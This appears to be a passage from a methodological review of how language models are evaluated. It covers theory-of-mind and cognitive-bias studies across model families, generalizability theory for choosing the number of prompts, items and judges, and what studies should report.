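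*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) shows how relying on one test can distort a comparison between families. It compared GPT and Llama 2 models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs but struggled to recognise a faux pas, a remark that offends because the speaker doesn't know something. Faux pas was the only test on which Llama 2 beat people. Follow-up tests suggested that Llama 2 tended to say the speaker hadn't known, whatever the story, while the GPT models tended not to commit to an answer. A researcher who used only the faux pas test would have concluded that Llama 2 understood other minds better than the GPT models did.

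*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a reply to Kosinski, recommends borrowing methods from research on animals. Scientists in that field rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, and build a case from several kinds of evidence.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) adds evidence from inside the models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers gave the model pairs of closely matched stories, copied one attention head's output from one story into the other, and measured how far the answer shifted. Heads in the middle layers responded when a character's belief no longer matched the world, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer.

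The middle heads did the same for a photograph taken before an object moved, and for a copy of a Python variable that kept its old value. Across all the heads, the effects for beliefs and for code had a correlation of 0.87. Qwen therefore seems to solve these stories with a general method for handling outdated information. That is enough to meet the first of Hu and colleagues' definitions. Whether it meets the second depends on how people solve them, and brain imaging suggests that some brain regions respond more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs.

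Gemma-2-27B, from a different family, showed the same division between middle and later heads. But Sahin and colleagues ran only some of their analyses on it, and they say two models are too few to support a general claim.

### From one retired model to 41

A 2023 study by Trott and others tested false-belief reasoning in a single model, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI has since retired. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study on 41 open-weight models from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5.

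They reused the original 192 passages, which come from 12 scenarios with 16 versions each. In one scenario, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two places:

log odds = log P(garage) − log P(fridge)

The log odds should be positive if David was away when Marta moved the wine and negative if he was there. The other versions change which of the two places the passage mentions first, and whether it ends with what David thinks or where he looks.

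Trott and colleagues called a model sensitive to the character's knowledge if its log odds differed reliably between the two situations, after correcting for testing 41 models. Fourteen models (34%) met this standard, all in the right direction. A sensitive model can still answer badly. For example, if its log odds were 3 when David was away and 1 when he was there, it would favour the garage both times and be right only half the time.

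| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Average of the 41 models | 56.4% |
| Best model (OLMo 2 13B) | 74.5% |
| People | 82.7% |

*The human figure comes from 613 people in the 2023 study, who read one passage each.*

The best open models did about as well as text-davinci-002 had in 2023, so the original study had tested a model near the top of this range. Readers who took that model as typical would have expected about 74% from other models, but the 41 models averaged only six points better than guessing. Such overestimates are probably common, because researchers tend to choose the most impressive model available.

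The 34% depends on which models were tested, so it doesn't estimate the share of all language models that are sensitive. Trott and colleagues also tested seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and all were sensitive. Including them would raise the share to 21 of 48, or 44%, and leaving out the small Pythia models would change it again. The other 27 models may also be sensitive to what characters know, because a test with only 12 scenarios could easily miss a small effect.

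Accuracy was about eight points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters, while the amount of training data and whether the model had been trained to follow instructions made no clear difference. Together, these three properties explained less than half (44%) of the variation between models. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored higher than the 32-billion-parameter version, and none of the seven larger models, which scored between 57.8% and 73.4%, did better than the best smaller one.

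The average accuracy of instruction-trained models rose by less than three points when they were asked a question instead of being given a sentence to complete, so the prompt format doesn't explain the gap between models and people.

Testing many models also allowed a better comparison with people. Both people and models were more likely to give the object's original place when the passage said "David thinks" than when it said that he went to look. The human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' effects. Individual models ranged from more than ten times the human effect to about one and a half times its size in the opposite direction, so a study of one model could have supported nearly any conclusion. The effect of the character's knowledge was larger in people than in any model.

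Models from the same family also tended to agree on which passages favoured which place, so the 41 models provide less evidence than 41 unrelated ones would. Trott and colleagues limit their claims to the models they tested.

### False beliefs in stronger models

These are small and medium-sized open models, and their results don't hold for the leading ones. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. All four solved the standard stories about moved objects, and only Grok-3-mini made an error when asked what one character thinks another believes.

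To check for memorised answers, de Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes. The four models scored between 81% and 100% on the stories about misleading labels, so Ullman's result for GPT-3.5 no longer holds for most of these changes. But all four failed both stories in which an object sits on top of a container, and only GPT-5 got even partial credit when the containers were transparent. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. Claude described the story as a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower would be in plain view on the suitcase.

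Models from four companies made the same mistake, which suggests a weakness that is common among language models. It could also mean that the stories are unclear, since someone might walk to where they left a flower before looking around. There were only two stories of each kind and no human answers to compare with the models' answers.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models make a character believe something by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. To make someone wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard, for example, a model could send them away and then take the clock out. The researchers also used matching stories to ask the usual questions about what a character believes.

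| Model | Questions about beliefs | Bringing beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

*Share of 440 false-belief tasks solved, calculated from the published counts. In the question version, every answer for a task had to be right.*

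The table supports both "Claude can do this" and "Claude can't do this", depending on which results are considered. The Haiku models are both older and smaller than the other two Claude models, so the table doesn't show whether age or size matters. Doing well on the questions also doesn't predict doing well on the planning task. Gemini scored highest of the six models on the questions and GPT-5 scored lowest of the four stronger models, but GPT-5 was far ahead on the planning task.

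GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, who used a click-and-drag display while the models worked with text. But its success rate varied more than theirs when the setting of the same tasks changed between a hotel, a hospital and a wedding reception. Neither study covered the leading models of late 2026.

### Forty-five models and eight biases

Knipper and colleagues' study of cognitive biases covers many more families. Psychologists helped write 220 decision scenarios for eight biases, including anchoring, framing and representativeness (judging by resemblance to a stereotype). In one scenario, the reader must decide which of two people is the therapist, knowing only how they dress. A program filled in each scenario 25 ways and wrote every version at five levels of detail, which gave 27,500 prompts.

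The models gave biased answers between 17.8% and 57.3% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini had the lowest rate, and the smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, had the highest. Adding detail to the prompts made much less difference than changing the model, lowering the average rate from 39.0% to 34.5%. Detail had a larger effect on single biases, lowering availability bias by up to 14.9 points but making models more likely to blame people's behaviour on their character.

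Resistance to bias, the share of answers that were not biased, rose with size in nearly every family.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.7% (0.5B) | 61.1% (7B) | 69.4% (72B) |
| Llama 3 | 45.3% (1B) | 61.3% (8B) | 73.5% (70B) |
| Gemma 2 | 56.8% (2B) | 57.2% (9B) | 71.0% (27B) |
| Gemma 3 | 47.9% (1B) | 54.5% (4B) | 67.6% (12B) |
| Falcon 3 | 53.4% (3B) | 60.3% (7B) | 57.8% (10B) |

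*Average resistance over eight biases. B stands for billion parameters.*

Size also mattered more than family. The nine models with seven to nine billion parameters, built on base models from six developers, had resistance scores between 53.6% and 64.6%, a range of 11 points. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the range was 27 points.

Knipper and colleagues say that larger models can reduce bias by up to 39.5%. That figure equals the gap between o4-mini and the smallest Qwen model, but these models differ in far more than size, and OpenAI hasn't published o4-mini's size. Comparisons within families are better evidence of the effect of size. They show smaller gains among the largest models, and Qwen's 32-billion and 72-billion-parameter models had the same score.

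The average also hides exceptions. On representativeness, Qwen's three largest models resisted slightly less (39% to 41%) than its smallest (43%). Further training can also matter more than model family. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason resisted framing 71% of the time, compared with 42% for Meta's own Llama of that size.

The weakest models' scores may be too high because answers unrelated to the options counted as unbiased. This could explain why the smallest Llama showed less anchoring bias than the 8-billion-parameter one.

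### Fifty variants of one model

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, tried to create a population from a single model. They randomly switched off about 10% of the model's units, kept the same units off for the whole experiment, and treated the resulting variant as one participant. They did this with 50 different sets of units to get 50 participants. If an effect disappears in most of the variants, it probably had weak support in the original model.

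Roberts and colleagues applied this to nine models with 66 million to 355 million parameters, including BERT and GPT-2, and repeated two earlier experiments. The first tested for typicality, the tendency to treat a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin. The variants showed the effect, but more weakly than the single models had. The second tested for structural priming, in which reading a sentence makes another with the same grammatical structure more likely. They found little sign of this effect, and concluded that studies of single models tend to overestimate how common human-like behaviour is.

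The priming result probably comes more from a better control than from the population of models tested. Roberts and colleagues also tried a preceding sentence with the same meaning but a different structure. In the models that responded to priming at all, it had about 96% as much effect. Testing the original models with that control might have led to the same conclusion.

The variants also share their training data and nearly all their parameters, so they show how well an effect persists when one model is slightly damaged, not whether it would appear in a model that someone else trained. Even fifty variants of GPT-2 can't replace a few models from other families. But for a researcher who has only one open model, testing variants is an easy way to check whether an effect is fragile.

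### What carries over within a family

A trend with size often predicts an untested model's score better than the scores of its relatives do. Suppose that nobody had tested the 14-billion-parameter model, one of seven Qwen 2.5 models. The average resistance of the other six is 58%, but a line between the next smaller and next larger models, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives 65%. The actual score was 66%. For the five models that have a neighbour on each side, the line is off by four points on average, and the family average by eight.

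The line predicts scores less accurately beyond the tested sizes. Between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen's resistance score rose by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in size. At that rate, it would have risen another five points by 72 billion, but it didn't rise at all.

The direction of a trend can hold across families even when the scores differ. Larger models did better on average on the false-belief passages, and in the 45-model study they resisted bias better in almost every family, although the studies used different tasks and scoring methods. A researcher who has tested small and medium Llama models can reasonably expect a larger one from the same release to resist bias at least as well overall. There is much less reason to expect this for a single bias, such as representativeness, or for a model with different training.

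A single model's score supports weaker conclusions about other models. The smallest Qwen model gave biased answers 57% of the time and the largest 31%, so the smallest model's score would have been a poor guide to the largest, and a worse one to language models in general.

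## How can a study be designed and reported to support a wider claim?

Researchers can use generalizability theory to work out how many prompts and items a benchmark study needs. Psychologists developed the theory to measure how much a test result depends on conditions such as who marked a student's essay and which question came up. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) used it to compare two human examiners with seven AI models that marked the same Chinese essays, and found the human marks more reliable overall.

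### Measuring each source of error

The researcher first names the conditions over which the result should hold, such as any reasonable wording of the instructions. The researcher then runs a study that varies those conditions and estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each, which is called its variance component. From these components, the researcher can calculate how precise a score would be with other numbers of prompts, items or runs, without collecting new data. Psychologists call the study a G study and the calculation a D study.

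Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through both steps with simulated data. Three language models score 120 written requests by learners of English, using four versions of the marking instructions and five runs of each, for a total of 7,200 scores. When the same model scores the same requests again with the same prompt, agreement is about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Many studies check only this agreement, which can't show whether another prompt or model would have ranked the requests differently.

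To include those differences, Kishore calculates

G = V / (V + error)

error = a/k + b/m + c/(km) + e/(kmr)

V is the variance of the real differences between requests, and k, m and r are the numbers of prompts, models and runs. Of the other variance components, a comes from changes in the ranking of requests between prompts, b from changes in that ranking between models, c from particular pairings of prompt and model, and e from chance differences between runs. In the simulated data, V is 1.089, a is 0.052, b is 0.154, c is 0.072 and e is 0.108. With one prompt, one model and one run, the error is 0.386 and G is 0.74.

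| Prompts | Models | Runs | Scores per request | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Four scores from two prompts and two models are more useful here than five runs of one prompt on one model. The order could be different with real data, because Kishore chose the components.

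### One prompt or ten?

In Kishore's example the models are the examiners. In a benchmark the model takes the exam, and the prompts and items are the main sources of error. Suppose a researcher wants to know a snapshot's average accuracy over all reasonable prompts and all items of one kind. The snapshot answers each of n items once, under a prompt chosen at random from k prompts. The error variance, which is the square of the standard error, is then

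error variance = P/k + R/n

P is the variance between the prompts' true average scores. R is the remaining variance between answers, including differences in item difficulty, random variation between runs and how well the prompt suits each item. In this invented example, P is 0.0009, so a typical prompt's true average is 3 percentage points from the overall average. R is 0.16, which is roughly the variance of right-or-wrong scores at 80% accuracy.

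| Items | Standard error, one prompt | Standard error, ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.0 points | 6.4 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 3.3 points | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |

Adding items can't reduce the error from using one prompt, because that error, P/k, doesn't depend on the number of items, n. With only 40 items, though, adding nine prompts hardly helps, so the researcher should write more items first.

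A researcher who used one prompt and the usual formula would report a standard error of 4.0 points for 100 items and 1.3 points for 1,000. The 95% interval would contain the average over all prompts about 88% of the time with 100 items but 55% with 1,000, because adding items narrows the interval around the average for that one prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. When one LLM judge with one prompt replaced the voters, the usual intervals did reasonably well with 100 matches but contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time with 2,000.

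The formula also gives the size of study needed for a chosen precision. Two prompts can't give a standard error of 2 points, however many items are used, because variation between prompts alone contributes 2.1 points. Three prompts need 1,600 items, five need about 730 and ten need about 520. Because the snapshot answers each item once, going from three prompts to ten reduces the number of replies by about two thirds, and the only extra work is writing and checking seven prompts. If several items share a scenario, R/n has to be multiplied by the design effect.

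P has to be estimated from a pilot study. A researcher might test ten prompts, each on its own 100 items, and find that the ten scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, or a variance of 0.0025. The choice of items accounts for R/100 = 0.0016 of that variance, which leaves 0.0009 for the prompts, or a standard deviation of 3 points. This estimate is rough. Even if the researcher knew each prompt's true score exactly, a standard deviation of 3 points across ten prompts would be compatible with a true standard deviation between about 2.1 and 5.5 points. With four prompts, the range would be 1.7 to 11.2 points. Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases that experts have checked.

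Researchers can also decide the number of runs as they go. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends repeating a test until the estimate reaches a precision set in advance or the budget runs out. The target should be the width of the interval around the estimate, because stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant would produce too many false alarms.

LLM judges add an error that behaves like the error from prompts. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and measured their reliability with a coefficient like G. Two judges scoring 30 items and one judge scoring 77 both reached 0.75, but one judge could not reach 0.8 with any number of items. Asking judges to pick the better of two replies, instead of scoring them, removed nearly all of this limit but introduced an order bias, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often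 when its reply came first.

### When prompts seem to matter little

In some studies, prompts contribute very little to the variation in results. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, using several kinds of prompt. They compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils had learned, and estimated how much each source contributed to the variation in the squared error.

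| Source | Share of variation in error |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 2% |
| Model | 7% |
| Model and prompt together | 2% |
| Model, prompt and transcript together | 14% |
| Model, aspect of teaching and transcript together | 19% |
| Remaining variation | 24% |

*Selected sources, median estimates.*

Hardy and Kim conclude that changing the prompt or the model is unlikely to fix the errors reliably, since the models share many of them. That is a sensible reading, but the 2% estimate for the prompt's share is uncertain. Its interval runs from 0% to 58%, because a few kinds of prompt are weak evidence about prompts in general. The 14% also means that prompts affected the ratings of particular lessons, in ways that differed between models.

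A factor that explains little of the variation between single answers can cause most of the error in an average. In the invented example, prompts account for 0.6% of the variance of one answer. When a study uses one prompt, the choice of prompt accounts for 36% of the error variance of a score on 100 items and 85% on 1,000, because averaging over items reduces the error from every other source.

The same caution applies to Messing's results on MMLU, where prompts explained 2.7% of the error variance in a design with 200 questions and four prompts. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the prompts. But using all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would cut the variance from the choice of questions about seventyfold, while the effect each prompt has across all questions would not shrink.

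Messing had also left out a fifth prompt, which didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they gave an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 2.7% to 70%. The researcher therefore has to decide which prompts count as reasonable paraphrases before measuring their effect, and exclude any that change the task or break the scoring.

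The largest source of error also depends on the benchmark. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that the choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the error variance and prompt wording less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination of five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. Researchers can run a small pilot to find out which of these is worth spending more on.

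### Why model versions are different

A study of one snapshot can't estimate how much results vary between model versions, because estimating a variance requires at least two values. It therefore can't add model versions to the formula as another source of error, with a component divided by the number of versions tested. Its 1,000 items and ten prompts contain no information about how much the next snapshot will differ.

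Testing several releases doesn't solve the problem either. The method treats the tested conditions as random draws from the population the claim is about. Ten paraphrases of a prompt can be roughly random draws, since there is no reason for the tenth to be better than the first, but releases come in order, and developers try to improve each one. On the reflection items and semantic illusions, text-davinci-003 scored 8%, ChatGPT 63% and GPT-4 94%. Treated as random draws, these scores have an average of 55% and a standard deviation of 44 points, which would allow almost any score for the next model. Someone who saw the order would have predicted a score near the top. Extending a trend can fail too, as it did for intuitive errors.

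Researchers can instead treat the tested versions as fixed and limit the claim to those versions. Kishore shows that treating the three models as a fixed panel raises G for four prompts and one run from 0.93 to 0.98 on the same data, because disagreement between the models no longer counts as error under the narrower claim. Messing also treats models as fixed, arguing that researchers usually choose them deliberately and don't want to generalize to a population of models.

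A study of several releases should report each score with its date and leave out the average. Any claim about a new release requires testing that release.

### Ways to vary the prompt

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, ran many prompts on the same items. A language model wrote, on average, more than 200 paraphrases of each task's instructions, and a person removed the 10% to 16% that were wrong. The researchers ran the rest on 100 items per task. On 15 of 25 tasks, they found two correct paraphrases that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. These were the most extreme pairs among thousands, so two paraphrases chosen at random would usually agree better. This method measures how every prompt performs, but it needed about 6.5 million replies.

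Giving each item a random prompt, as in the worked example, takes no more model runs than using one prompt. It estimates the average over prompts well but gives little information about any single prompt, since 1,000 items spread over 100 prompts leave only ten items for each. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark of tasks that involve several documents, uses a related design. It draws several complete test sets and randomly chooses features such as the instructions, format and document order, so the scores also show how much these choices affect results.

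Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed a method called PromptEval that estimates how all the prompts perform from a small share of the possible replies. It assigns prompts to items so that every prompt gets about the same number of items and every item about the same number of prompts. In its simplest form, it then fits

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − q))

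where q is the quality of the prompt and d the difficulty of the item. If a prompt happened to get hard items, the model takes that into account. PromptEval estimates each prompt's score from the marks it has and the predicted probabilities for the items that prompt didn't get.

The result is a distribution of scores. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest treating the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a user with no such experience might get. The last two interpretations assume that the best and worst of the chosen templates resemble what experts and beginners write, and nobody can check that from the scores.

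| Method | Replies for 1,000 items and 100 prompts | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1,000 | Score under that prompt |
| Random prompt for each item | 1,000 | Average over prompts |
| PromptEval | About 2,000 to 4,000 | Distribution of scores over prompts |
| Every prompt on every item | 100,000 | Every prompt's score and every item's result |

*The PromptEval figure assumes the same relative cost as in its published tests.*

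The savings depend on the fitted formula. The simplest version of the formula treats a prompt that helps on one item as helping on all of them. Individual answers don't always follow that pattern, so PromptEval suits claims about averages better than claims about which stories a model gets right. Estimating the extreme percentiles also takes more replies than estimating the median.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models on all of MMLU with each of 100 prompt templates. The choice of template made little difference to scores averaged over all 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, however, the gap between the best and worst templates averaged around 10 points for most models. A claim about one narrow skill therefore needs more attention to prompts than a claim about a broad average.

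### Should each model get its own best prompt?

Another option is to look for the prompt that suits each model best, because a shared prompt may favour one model by accident, and people who build a product will adjust the prompt to the model they choose. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend comparing models by their best prompts for such developers, and by an average over prompts to measure how robust a model is. The choice can change the result. On one set of simple language tasks, models based on Llama matched those based on Google's T5 under their best prompts but fell behind on average, because the Llama models did badly on many paraphrases of the prompts.

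The main objection is that the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, and a researcher tests each on a different set of 100 items, with a standard error of 4 points. The highest score will be about 6 points too high on average. Trying more prompts increases this overestimate, so a developer who tries 50 prompts for its own model and two for a rival's gives its own model an unfair advantage. Messing cites Llama 4, which had 27 private variants tested on Chatbot Arena before launch, though only the best variant's score was published.

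Choosing a prompt on the same items used to report its score biases that score. Researchers can remove this bias by using separate items for each step, as *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) does when it tunes prompts with a limited number of calls. Every model should get the same tuning budget. Even then, the score reflects both the model and the tuning method, and it overstates the results people will get when they type their own questions. A score under a tuned prompt is therefore better evidence of a model's capability than of its usual behaviour.

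### What to report, and what to rerun

Readers can judge the scope of a claim only if they know what the researchers did. Anand examined 227 papers that used an LLM judge to compare systems. Of these, 91% named the judge, but only 39% gave its version, 46% reported any uncertainty and 20% said whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation.

| What to report | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
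| Exact snapshot and dates of testing | Check whether an alias has moved or a pinned version has drifted |
| Full text of every prompt, including the system prompt | Repeat the test and judge whether the paraphrases are equivalent |
| Reasoning effort, tools, token limit, temperature and scoring rule | Find differences in setup that could explain a different score |
| Every reply, item by item | Rescore the answers and compare later models on the same items |
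| Interval, and which sources of error it covers | See which claims the interval supports |

The last row matters because two correct intervals for the same score can have very different widths. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, points out that two models can differ clearly on a benchmark's own questions without differing clearly on similar questions in general. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 computer tasks, gives intervals that account only for variation between repeated runs of those tasks. These intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none when Messing also allowed for other tasks and other software around the model.

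Saving the replies can also reveal faults in the study. Anand sent each request to the judges three times to measure how much their scores varied. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies, because the service was returning stored replies instead of new ones. The judges would have looked almost perfectly consistent if Anand hadn't recorded the identifier of every response.

Official guidance on these matters is new. In January 2026, NIST published draft practices for running and reporting benchmarks in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. An international network of government AI institutes completed its first guidance in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

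A study should also set aside a fixed group of items and prompts to rerun on the model's next release, because nobody can calculate in advance how that release will score. If about 20% of results change between releases, 150 items are enough to detect a 10-point difference reliably. The researcher should choose the items at random, because picking those the first snapshot got wrong would make almost any successor look better.

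When researchers test a new snapshot, it helps to rerun the old one on the same day, while the provider still offers it. If both scores differ from the original study's, the cause is probably the setup or the hosting. Keeping some items unpublished makes it less likely that the new model was trained on them.

### One conclusion, three claims

Suppose the researcher whose model snapshot got 30 of 40 false-belief items right had concluded that "language models understand false beliefs". The table gives three narrower claims to replace that one. The original 40 items support only the first, and the scores in the second and third are invented.

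| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "In March 2026, this snapshot answered 30 of these 40 stories correctly with the prompt printed here." | The 40 saved replies, a checked answer key and a scoring rule that read the replies correctly |
| "This snapshot answers about 75% of two-choice stories about moved objects correctly, averaged over ordinary wordings." | About 600 stories from unrelated scenarios, chosen without regard to the results, with ten checked prompts assigned at random, for an interval of about ± 4 points |
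| "Twelve models from six developers, all available in March 2026, scored between 58% and 91% on such stories." | The same design for all twelve, with a score and interval for each and an account of how the researcher chose them |

The first claim requires 40 replies, the second about 600 and the third about 7,200. The figure of 600 assumes that results vary between prompts as much as they did in the worked example, so researchers should check this in a pilot. The third claim covers only the twelve named models, not their successors.

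None of the three uses the word "understand". To support that word, the researcher would also need altered stories and results from people on the same items.
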